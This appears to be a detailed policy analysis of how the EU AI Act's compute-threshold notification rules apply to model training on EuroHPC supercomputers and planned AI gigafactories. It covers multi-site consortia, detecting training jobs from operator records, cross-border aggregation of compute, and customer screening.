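The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines "operator" as a provider, deployer, product manufacturer, importer, distributor or authorised representative, so a centre that only runs other people's training jobs is not an operator under the Act. The Act does not require the centre to check whether a customer has notified or to count compute against the threshold. It also does not require the centre to answer the AI Office's requests for information about a model, which go to the provider.

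A centre can still become a provider by developing a model itself. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed ALIA-40B and trained it on MareNostrum 5, which the centre operates. It has a provider's duties for ALIA-40B but not for EuroLLM, which another team trained on the same machine.

The Act does not prohibit a centre from voluntarily telling the AI Office about a suspicious run, but the centre's lawyers may well advise against it because its hosting agreement imposes a duty of confidentiality.

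### What the AI Office can demand since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market when the rules took effect, such as EuroLLM-9B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can request documents and other information from a provider. It can also evaluate the model through an interface or the source code. It can require the provider to reduce risks, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a university with an annual income of €400 million, 3% would be €12 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

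These powers concern the provider and its model, and none expressly allows the AI Office to order a supercomputing centre to end a job. Staff are also limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect.

The digital omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, left the thresholds and dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but in the chapter on general-purpose models it amended only a provision on codes of practice. It also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure.

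The omnibus gave the AI Office new inspection powers over certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose developer also made the underlying model. Officials can enter the company's premises, copy its records and seal rooms. A EuroHPC centre where the company once had an allocation would hardly count as the company's premises, so these powers probably do not cover the centre's supercomputer.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, which the Parliament or the Council can block. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models would soon pass the threshold. It also reported that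 the Commission had not committed to an update. No change appears to have followed. If the Commission raised the figure to 10²⁶, only JUPITER could plausibly host a reportable run.

### When does the Act apply to university research?

The Act does not apply to models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", or to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A university that trains a very large model, studies it and never lets anyone else use it would normally not have to report it.

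This changes when the model is released. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when its developer first uploads it to a public repository for download in the EU, even if it is free. A model kept in-house may also count, because the Commission includes internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act. The Act could also cover a university hospital that used its own model to help treat patients.

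The Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", and a public university that gives away its research might also argue that its activity is not commercial. But the definition expressly includes free supply, and under the EU's general product rules a non-profit organisation can act commercially. The answer depends on the case, and the argument is weak for a consortium that wants companies to build on its model.

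It is also unclear when the duties begin. According to the Act's recital 97, they apply once the model is on the market, and the second research exclusion supports that reading. Yet the notification rule refers to a model that *will* meet the requirement, and the Commission wants notice before training ends. These positions can be reconciled if a developer that intends to release its model counts as a future provider. A team that plans only research could then train without notifying, but would have to notify promptly if it later decided to release the model.

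Below 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider of a free and open-source model doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary. A licence that allows only research use does not qualify for this exemption. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, a model with systemic risk gets no open-source exemption.

### Ten universities on machines in three states

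Suppose ten universities plan an open language model and estimate its total compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Slovenian university coordinates the project. EuroHPC grants time on MareNostrum 5 in Spain, while the Italian and Finnish partners apply to their national allocators for time on Leonardo and LUMI.

| Machine | Work | Compute (FLOP) | Days if the run had the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁴ | 38 |
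| Leonardo (Italy) | Further pretraining | 3 × 10²⁴ | 20 |
| LUMI (Finland) | Private synthetic data and fine-tuning | 2 × 10²⁴ | 13 |

No centre hosts more than 55% of the computation, and none of the three allocators grants enough compute to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at the assumed utilisation. The total still exceeds the threshold because the Act counts all the compute used for a model, regardless of where it ran.

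When a consortium releases a model, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, though the provider may be the consortium itself. As coordinator, the Slovenian university would therefore probably have to send the Commission a single notice. It would not have to notify the Spanish, Italian, Finnish or Slovenian authorities separately. The other nine universities would have no duty to notify, but they would have to give the coordinator their figures. If the consortium agreement does not name the provider, each university may assume that another has notified.

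The notification date depends on the grants. Suppose the Spanish and Italian grants arrive in April, and pretraining starts in May while the Finnish application is still pending. The consortium has secured 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. If it reasonably expects the Finnish grant, it should notify before May. If it cannot predict the outcome, the two-week notification period starts when the grant arrives. If Finland refuses and the consortium drops the last stage, it does not need to notify.

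The universities could argue in their notice that the model poses no systemic risk. Their case would be quite good, since the Commission compares a model with the most advanced current ones and considers how far it exceeds the threshold, and this model exceeds it by only 10%. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to exempt a model. All the systemic-risk duties would continue to apply until the Commission accepted the universities' argument.

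If the AI Office found a serious danger after release, it could order the provider to withdraw the model. But the university could not retrieve copies that others had already downloaded, so early notice is especially valuable for an open model.

### How the American rules differ

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. The ten universities' model would use about a ninth of that. Both laws focus on making developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and neither requires them to report a training run as such.

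In Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The reports would cover planned and current training, the security of that work, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

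| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Notice of a training run | Duty on the owner of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | From the provider, within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the line | None |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | From companies, before and during training | Report the location and capacity of very large clusters |
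| SB 53 (California) | 10²⁶ | None; developers report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10²⁶ | None; large developers register and report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |

The executive order also required any organisation that owned a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre to report it. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, four times JUPITER's capacity, so a similar rule in Europe would cover none of today's EuroHPC machines, though it might cover a gigafactory. The authorities would learn from such a report where the machine was, but not which models were trained on it.

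The order's lower threshold for biological models would affect Europe's public machines much more, since even MeluXina and Vega could reach it within six weeks. The AI Act has no equivalent threshold, and a model that generates only protein or DNA sequences would probably not count as general-purpose. Yet these narrow but possibly dangerous models are the kind a scientific supercomputer might host.

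### How a missing report would come to light

Spreading the machines across many countries does little to complicate the reporting duty, because the provider adds up its own compute and notifies a single authority, whether it used one machine or twelve. The difficulty arises when a provider miscounts, misunderstands the research exclusion or deliberately fails to report.

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if nobody has notified it of the model, and can fine the provider, but it has to learn of the model first. The scientific panel can alert it, and companies that build on a model can complain. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders can check new releases against it. These ways of finding unreported models all work best once a model is public.

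While a training run is under way, most evidence of it is in the records of computing centres and allocators. In the ten-university example, those records are in three countries. Each centre would see a project using the time it was granted, and none would have a legal duty to ask about computing time at the other two.

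## Can operators see a large training run, and can its parts be added up across borders?

The operator of a supercomputer can see a large training run on its own machine using records it already keeps. These show which project used how many accelerators and for how long, and the operator can often tell what kind of work the project was doing. Adding up a run that used machines in several countries is simple arithmetic, but the centres that hold the figures have no routine way to pool them and are often not allowed to share them freely.

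### What one centre already records

To run a large program on a supercomputer, a user submits a job to the scheduler, the software that queues requests and assigns parts of the machine. The user specifies how many nodes or accelerators the job needs, for how long, and which project's grant will cover the time. When the job ends, the scheduler stores an accounting record.

Supercomputing centres have kept records of individual jobs for decades. *Improving the Efficiency of a Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Power Management System* (2025) uses a log from NASA's iPSC/860, a 128-node machine of the early 1990s. The log covers more than 18,000 jobs and lists each job's submission time, running time, node count, user, group and program number.

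Modern centres also measure what the chips are doing. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) uses accounting data from 32,322 GPU jobs on Perlmutter, an American public supercomputer, all running the materials simulation program VASP. The researchers used these records to predict a new job's resource needs when it was submitted, with at least 88% accuracy. They also used readings from the GPUs to predict power consumption every ten seconds, with up to 92% accuracy.

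European centres have similar tools. The Jülich centre, which hosts JUPITER, uses LLview to monitor the whole system and produce a detailed report on each job, according to *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024). The Max Planck Society's computing centre has dashboards that pick out wasteful jobs, such as those that occupy GPU nodes without using the GPUs. Both centres built these tools to save time and energy, but the same data would help an overseer.

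A training run that lasts several weeks rarely appears as one job. Centres limit how long a job may run, often to a day or two, so the developer saves the model's state and continues in a new job. Under a two-day limit, a 30-day run would appear as at least 15 jobs. To see the whole run, the operator has to add up the jobs by project, which it already does to deduct their usage from the grant.

If those jobs occupied 1,000 of MareNostrum 5's H100s for the full 30 days, the project would use 720,000 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. The operator could track the total daily instead of waiting for the annual usage report.

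### Inferring the type and size of a job

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that compute providers use records like these to help regulators. A provider would secure its machines, keep records, verify what customers report and, where the law allows, cut off those who break the rules. They argue that a provider can determine what type of job ran and how much compute it used without reading the customer's code or data.

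The proposal rests largely on information that providers already hold. Heim and colleagues examined privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. Apart from customers' personal details, they describe four kinds of data:

| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of accelerators, hours of use | Yes |
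| Cluster | Power consumption, traffic between nodes | Yes |
| Node | How heavily a job uses the accelerators and their memory | Some do |
| Workload | Code, training data, training settings | No |

In these data, a very large training run should look different from most other work. It uses many accelerators at once, at a fairly constant rate. Its nodes exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet, whereas a model answering users' questions constantly receives requests from outside.

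A provider can estimate the size of the job in two ways. The theoretical method uses the hardware formula with an assumed utilisation, as in the MareNostrum example. The empirical method replaces that assumed figure with measurements, such as the processor's count of executed instructions. If measurements showed that the 720,000 GPU-hours ran at 25% of peak speed, the estimate would fall from 1.0 × 10²⁴ to 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

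Standard monitoring tools often report "utilisation" as the share of time in which a GPU was doing any work at all. A chip can be busy 100% of the time and still reach only 40% of its peak speed, because it spends part of each calculation waiting for data. An operator who put 100% into the formula instead of 40% would overestimate the compute by a factor of 2.5. Heim and colleagues note that power does not rise in proportion to performance, so it is not a simple substitute.

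Their procedure for checking a job starts before the job runs. The provider lists which of its hardware could train a leading model efficiently, collects examples of different jobs on that hardware, and uses them to set technical thresholds or train a classifier. It then asks each relevant customer what they will use the hardware for and compares the answer with the automatic classification. If the two disagree or the classifier is unsure, a person follows up. At a EuroHPC centre, the project proposal already states what the user will use the hardware for.

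Without seeing code or data, a provider cannot currently verify which dataset a developer used or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will help. This technique uses protected areas inside a chip to let a customer prove one fact about a job while keeping the rest secret. Nobody had fully tested it for this purpose when they wrote.

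### How accurate is the classification?

The studies so far report high accuracy under fairly favourable conditions. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) offered researchers an early public dataset of 3,430 labelled jobs from a working supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each job came with about 60 seconds of readings on GPU use, memory and temperature. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on this data reached 95% accuracy in telling ten model architectures apart. However, every job in the challenge was a deep-learning job, so this result does not establish how well a classifier separates AI from other work, such as climate simulation.

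Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether the current a chip draws reveals what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered 17 language models, each during training and during inference (the use of a finished model), and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier first decided whether the work was AI and then whether it was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data.

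Training stood out mainly because of the optimiser update, when the chip rewrites the model's parameters at the end of each step. Memory transfers limit the speed of this phase, so the chip draws less power than during the calculations before it. The sensor took ten million readings a second, but the classifier did almost as well with 1/256 as many.

The main limit is scale. All the recordings came from a single chip, and the models had 4 to 21 billion parameters. JUPITER has about 24,000 accelerators, and a large run spreads each training step across thousands of them. The method also needs hardware at the site. Gargiulo and Kulp want an external sensor because software readings come from whoever runs the machine, and a regulator may not want to rely on a company's own figures. An external sensor matters less when a public centre hosts someone else's project, since the centre has no obvious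 reason to misreport it, than when the centre trains its own model, as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center did with ALIA-40B.

Identifying training jobs from network traffic has been tested at a larger scale. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Huawei Cloud researchers and academics built to find faults in training jobs. It uses only network switch records of which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. It groups accelerators that communicate with one another, then merges groups that occupy the same servers. From one minute of data, it found 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the teams running the jobs helped to confirm the result.

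The system also reconstructs the timing of training steps. Each step ends with a burst of traffic as the accelerators combine their results, so the bursts mark the boundaries between steps. In a test with 1,024 GPUs, the reconstructed timeline differed from the job's own logs by no more than 0.3%. But Jiang and colleagues worked on a platform dedicated to training language models, where they showed that their software can separate one training job from another. They did not show that it can distinguish training from scientific simulations, which also exchange data in regular patterns. A EuroHPC scheduler already records which nodes belong to which job, so the step timing would be more useful there than the job separation.

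A classifier built for one purpose may not work for another. *Minos* (2026), a study of GPU work on large clusters, found that categories based on how programs perform do not match the patterns in their power use. The German study describes automatic classification as feasible but challenging because jobs vary widely in length and size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could also become harder to separate as their computing patterns converge. Reinforcement learning already mixes the two, because the model has to generate answers before the training procedure can reward those answers.

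Even a small error rate matters when a centre runs many jobs. A classifier with a 5% error rate would mislabel 500 jobs a month on a machine that handled 10,000. Heim and colleagues think that rate may be too high for reports to a regulator, so they suggest filtering jobs by size first. If only 20 of the 10,000 jobs were large enough to matter, the same error rate would produce about one mistake a month, which staff could resolve by reading the project proposal. A centre may therefore not need a sophisticated classifier for the largest runs.

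### What an operator may pass on

The centre's contract with EuroHPC limits what it can do with this knowledge. EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a draft for mid-range machines that names the Greek network operator GRNET as host, shows the terms in detail. Later agreements may differ.

The draft gives EuroHPC good access to the records. The centre must collect data on access time and resource use "in a traceable and auditable way". EuroHPC may audit how the centre allocated and used the machine's resources, and the clause does not restrict this right to Union time. EuroHPC can also visit the site with seven days' notice. The centre must keep audit records online for at least 90 days and then store them offline. An overseer reviewing a year-long project would probably have to request the earliest records from an archive.

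The centre must also give EuroHPC any information relevant to EuroHPC's duties, which concern running and sharing the supercomputers, not supervising AI models. This would include telling EuroHPC that a project had used far more time than its grant allowed. It is less clear that the centre could report a project that stayed within its grant but might be training a model above the AI Act's threshold.

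The draft's confidentiality clause covers documents and information that EuroHPC or the centre has marked confidential in writing. The centre may disclose them if the other party agrees, or if a law or a binding order from a competent authority requires it. The AI Act does not require computing centres to make such disclosures. The Commission may also audit the centre, but only within its existing powers, so this does not give the AI Office a new right to inspect job records.

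The centre's duty to protect users' personal data and trade secrets can cover job records. A record that names a researcher is personal data, and a company may regard the size of its training run as a trade secret. The centre could most safely share totals without names, such as the GPU-hours that all language-model projects used in a month, but nobody could use such totals to add up one developer's grants.

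The centre and EuroHPC could change this through the user terms, which they draft jointly, by telling applicants from the start that certain usage figures may go to a named authority. EuroHPC could also add a sharing clause to its standard contract for new hosts. Under EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024), hosts of AI factories may deviate from that contract only with the Governing Board's consent, so the clause would apply to each new host that signed it. Existing contracts would need separate amendments.

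### Adding up three grants

To combine figures from several centres, an overseer needs a common unit, a way to recognise the same developer, and access to the records.

The unit of measurement is the easiest problem to fix. At 40% utilisation, one million GPU-hours deliver about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP on A100 chips and about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times as much, on H100-class chips. GPU-hours from machines with different chips therefore can't simply be added together.

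Suppose a research institute trains one model with three grants of computing time. EuroHPC gives it time on MareNostrum 5, and its partners in Italy and Finland get time on Leonardo and LUMI through national allocations.

| Machine | Chip | GPU-hours | FLOP per GPU-hour | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5 (Spain) | H100 | 3 million | 1.42 × 10¹⁸ | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Leonardo (Italy) | A100 | 7 million | 4.49 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
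| LUMI (Finland) | MI250X | 6 million | 5.52 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| All three | | 16 million | | 1.07 × 10²⁵ |

Each grant is well below the reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but together they exceed it by 7%. An overseer who treated all 16 million hours as H100 time would get 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the correct figure. One who treated them all as A100 time would get 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and wrongly conclude that no report was required.

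LUMI creates a smaller counting problem because each of its MI250X accelerators contains two processors, which the scheduler lists as separate GPUs. The Finnish grant could appear as 6 million hours if a report counts accelerators, or 12 million if it counts processors. The three centres would need to agree on such definitions before exchanging figures, or convert everything to FLOP themselves.

The total is an estimate. If utilisation were 20% on all three machines, the institute would have used 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 60%, 1.6 × 10²⁵. Measurements from each centre would narrow this range, but the hours would still include failed experiments, which the Commission does not count. The total can give the AI Office good reason to ask the institute for its own calculation, but it cannot prove that the institute missed a report.

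Recognising the developer is harder. The Spanish record may name the institute's director, the Italian one a professor in Bologna and the Finnish one a researcher in Helsinki, each under a different project title. A common login would confirm that these are three real people at three institutions, but not that they are working on the same model. To show that, the applications would need a shared identifier for the model or a question about other computing grants for the same work.

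How easily an overseer can get the records depends more on the number of machines than on the number of allocators. LUMI's operator, CSC, runs the projects of all twelve allocators through one scheduler. An overseer could therefore get the institute's usage from three operators without asking every allocator that might have granted it time. The allocators would still hold the applications, which explain what the time was for. If the institute also used a national machine such as Switzerland's Alps, EuroHPC's audit rights would not cover that machine.

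### The EuroHPC Federation Platform

The EuroHPC Federation Platform, which a consortium led by CSC is developing, could supply part of the missing information. Its first release launched on 15 April 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform*, 2026) and lets users reach several EuroHPC machines through one access point with one login.

According to IT4Innovations, which contributes to the project, the platform extends LUMI's MyAccessID login to other machines, so researchers can log in to each with their home institution's identity. It can also issue temporary certificates for direct connections, so a centre doesn't have to rely on keys that users email.

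According to a preview on LUMI's website, the platform also has a dashboard where users can see and manage everything EuroHPC has allocated to them, on any system. The programme of ISC, a supercomputing conference, lists managing and monitoring allocations across systems among the platform's features. If EuroHPC can search these records by project or organisation, it could add up a developer's Union grants without contacting each centre.

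The federation platform's coverage has gaps. The first release served new projects and allocations, so older grants may be missing. It connected "multiple" machines, and the LUMI team confirms that LUMI is one of them, but the announcement did not list the rest. AI factories and quantum computers were to join in later releases. The original call for tenders, EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2023), covered only supercomputers that EuroHPC owns, which leaves out purely national machines.

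The largest gap is the computing time that countries themselves allocate on EuroHPC machines. The description of the dashboard mentions only resources allocated by EuroHPC. In the three-grant example, the platform would therefore show the 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on MareNostrum 5, or 40% of the total, and miss the Italian and Finnish grants. If EuroHPC had awarded all three grants, the platform could in principle contain data on the whole run.

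New machines will keep the same division. At HammerHAI, a German AI factory, EuroHPC and the German side will each allocate their own share (EuroHPC JU, 2026). National allocators could enter their grants in the common system, and the 2026 amendment already allows member states to give some of their computing time to EuroHPC, but neither step is compulsory.

### Can one model train at several sites at once?

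The institute in the example could train on its three machines one after another, copying the model from each to the next. Training on all three at once is harder because accelerators ordinarily have to combine their results after each step, and the connections between cities are much slower than those inside a supercomputer.

Large companies already train across more than one site. According to Lockwood's notes, Google has linked groups of its chips within and between data centres to train one model synchronously. The notes also quote Microsoft's Mark Russinovich as saying that training across data centres, or even regions, is inevitable at the largest scale. These companies own the sites and can build fast networks between them.

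Newer methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data. After a fixed number of steps, the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. If they do this every 100 steps instead of every step, they communicate roughly 100 times less often. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier work, variants of the method worked for models of up to 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication.

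The drawback of this saving is that the sites' copies of the model drift apart while they work separately, and averaging the changes can lose some of what each copy learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this loss as the method's central limitation. It also cites evidence that DiLoCo can match or beat ordinary training with the same amount of compute, so the loss does not necessarily make the final model worse.

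The most detailed recent results come from Google. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let groups of chips work at different paces. Each group sends parts of its model to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived without waiting for the slowest group. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training.

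Researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using eight groups. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on vision tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for the same model trained in the ordinary way. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters scored 67.9 on text, compared with 68.4 under ordinary training. The largest model compared had 9 billion parameters and also matched ordinary training.

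Another experiment combined two generations of Google's chips in one run. The slowest groups of chips were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers then added further differences in speed. The model's quality stayed close to that of a run in which every group waited for the others. EuroHPC's machines differ more, because LUMI has AMD chips and the other large systems have Nvidia chips, which use different software.

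Most of these experiments did not test the method over long distances. In a separate trial, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can often provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation over the same kind of network. *DiLoCoX* (2025) had reported pretraining a model with 107 billion parameters over a network of 1 gigabit per second.

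The compute used in a trial depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. By the usual formula, Google's 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. A model the size of DiLoCoX's would have to train on nearly 16 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The trials make a regulated run across several sites more plausible, but those with published token counts are hundreds of times too small to demonstrate one. None of the trials ran between EuroHPC centres, whose schedulers would also have to make large parts of several machines available at the same time.

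A run's compute is counted in much the same way whether the sites work together or in turn. Each site's scheduler records its own accelerators and hours, which are converted to FLOP and added up. When sites work together, the data they exchange provides additional evidence. Heim and colleagues note that providers already measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, and that its timing and volume can indicate whether machines elsewhere are taking part in the same run. An operator in Finland that saw regular exchanges with a centre in Italy would know that its own figure was incomplete, but would still need the Italian centre's hours to calculate the total.

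## What will the AI gigafactories change?

The AI gigafactories will put most of Europe's publicly supported AI compute into a few very large sites, whose operators will sell most of the computing time commercially. The compute used in a large training run will be easier to add up there, because one operator will hold the usage records for a whole site. But most customers will not have to write the project proposals that EuroHPC requires of its users today. Operators must screen their customers instead, and the tender lets each bidder decide much of how to do this.

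### Seven sites in two sizes

EuroHPC JU and a group of national authorities opened a joint tender for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide them into medium and large sites, which consortia will build in two phases.

| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, Phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
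| Minimum H100-equivalents, Phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per project, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, Phase 2 (planned maximum) | €400 million | €800 million |
| Minimum power for computing, Phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

At their minimum sizes, the seven sites would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 16 times as many as the nine EuroHPC machines compared earlier.

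Only Phase 1 has secure EU funding. The EU has €1 billion available from its current budget, but the other €4 billion depends on its 2028–2034 budget. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the €1 billion with the size of the whole plan and notes that the chips will still be American.

The EU's contribution cannot exceed 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match it. Together they will normally pay at most about a third of that cost. The cap could prevent the EU from paying the full €1 billion planned for a large site. To receive that much, the site would need computing equipment costing at least €5.9 billion, while EuroHPC JU estimates the investment for an entire gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more.

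The law allowed the EU either to help pay for the equipment and own part of it, or to buy computing time in advance. The tender uses the second option, as the think tank Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC owns today's supercomputers, but it will be a customer of the gigafactories, so its influence over them will depend heavily on the contract.

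EuroHPC JU originally wanted all bids by 12 November 2026. It later moved the deadline for large sites to 3 December and gave bidders for medium sites until February so that member states could finish their budget procedures. The bidders' identities may stay secret for some time, because EuroHPC JU treats tenders as confidential and will release no information on the award until it has notified the bidders. Polarise (2026), a German cloud company, announced in August that it intended to bid as part of a consortium. EuroHPC JU plans to select the winners in early 2027 and give them 18 months to begin operating (*EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call*, 2026), so the first sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

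### Who will hand out the computing time?

EuroHPC will allocate the computing time that the EU buys. Before the tender, EuroHPC told member states that each country would manage and allocate the time it buys itself. Countries without a gigafactory can buy time too. A site could therefore have as many public allocators as LUMI does, but they would control only a minority of its capacity.

Public buyers may not use all of this computing time themselves. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a non-binding briefing from June, the contract will let them resell their hours or pass them on commercially. A ministry that bought more time than its researchers needed could sell the rest, acting as a small cloud provider.

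Part of the public time will go to ready-made services, such as access to finished AI models, rather than to training. These services make up half of the first purchase at the medium sites and 40% at the large sites. The rest gives users direct access to the hardware or a managed platform for developing models.

The tender has one provision for very large training runs. If a public buyer needs an exceptional amount of computing power at once, for example to train a foundation model, the operator must try to provide it as a single block. The public buyer has to ask for the block, so at least one authority would know about the run before it began. A commercial customer could negotiate the same block with the operator without telling any public body, unless the screening rules required disclosure.

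The yearly usage report will not fill this gap because it covers only the EU's share of computing time, which the 17% cap will normally limit to about a sixth of the site's total.

### How a customer gets in

Gigafactory operators must screen access requests for their entire capacity. Under the regulation that the Council of the European Union adopted in January 2026, users from outside the EU must meet the same conditions as companies that want to join a gigafactory consortium. The eligible countries, which the June briefing calls "like-minded", include the EuroHPC Participating States, countries associated with the EU's main research and digital programmes, OECD members and countries that have certain technology agreements with the EU. The tender describes the gigafactories as open to a "global user base", which presumably means users from any of these countries.

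If an access agreement with an entity from outside the EU might raise concerns about the Union's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security", the operator must also get prior permission from the site's public governance body. This body consists of representatives of the Commission and of the countries that fund the site. According to the briefing, the Commission and each country have one seat, so a gigafactory funded by two countries would have a body with three members.

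The governance body must also approve any change in the site's ultimate ownership, any relocation of critical assets outside the EU and any significant change in the site's strategic purpose. It will regularly monitor the types of users and the operator's screening methods. If it finds the screening too weak, the tender allows it only to "suggest" further measures.

The operator appears to decide which agreements might raise concerns and need the body's approval. It might send the body anywhere from no cases to dozens a year, depending on how cautious it is. The members could detect a careless operator through their monitoring, but this would be difficult if they saw only categories such as "industry" or "research". They would need a list of the largest customers and the reasons for approving them.

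The tender's requirements and award criteria call for a "robust screening mechanism" but do not list the documents a customer must provide or the points an operator must check. The framework contract that each winning consortium will sign may add detail. Article I.18 of that contract is part of the legal basis for prior approval.

### An anti-money-laundering test, but not for customers

The EU applies a much more exact test to the coordinator, the company or public body that leads a gigafactory consortium. Legal entities or people within the EU must control the coordinator. The Council of the European Union takes its definition of control from the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, much as Egan and Heim borrowed from American rules.

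Under the tender, control means the power to exercise decisive influence, directly or through other companies. EuroHPC JU counts majority ownership through every layer up to the ultimate owners. It also considers veto rights, the board's membership, and commercial or financial ties that give an outsider control. The coordinator must file a declaration about its owners, and an EU validation service can demand supporting documents.

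| Party | Test of origin | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Seat in the EU and control from within it | EU validation service |
| Operator of the site | Seat and facilities in an EU member state | EuroHPC JU |
| Other consortium members and subcontractors | Seat in an eligible country | EuroHPC JU |
| Customers | EU or an eligible country; extra approval for some third-country entities | Operator, then the governance body |
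| Customers of a cloud company that resells time | The site's screening | Operator, probably with the cloud company's help |

The hypothetical start-up in Luxembourg with a Chinese parent could not be a coordinator. It may count as a European customer because its seat is in the EU, but that depends on whether the operator treats a European subsidiary as an entity "from" its parent's country. The tender's screening requirements do not settle this, and they do not mention the nationality of the people who will use the machine.

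American law will probably force operators to ask about ownership anyway. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. According to the June briefing, operators that buy American processors must follow any US restrictions on their use. These include the remote-access rule, which depends on a customer's ultimate parent. Its limit of about 760 H100s is 1% of a full medium gigafactory, so an operator could reach it with just one or two customers.

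The most precise ownership check at all seven sites might therefore come from the US government. This is awkward for a project meant to be protected from foreign laws, but it would at least give the sites a common minimum standard.

### One standard or seven?

The EU's requirements are the same for every site, but each bidder proposes its own way of meeting them. Seven winners could each have a different application form, a different definition of a suspicious customer and a governance body with different members.

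Bidders have little to gain from proposing an excellent screening system. Screening is one of seven criteria that evaluators consider under quality of service, which is worth 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical score makes up 40% of the first-stage result, so quality of service as a whole can add at most six points out of 100. A bid needs nine of the 15 points to stay in the competition, but screening has no minimum of its own. In the second stage, bidders can earn half of the points for scale and service from the number of accelerators alone.

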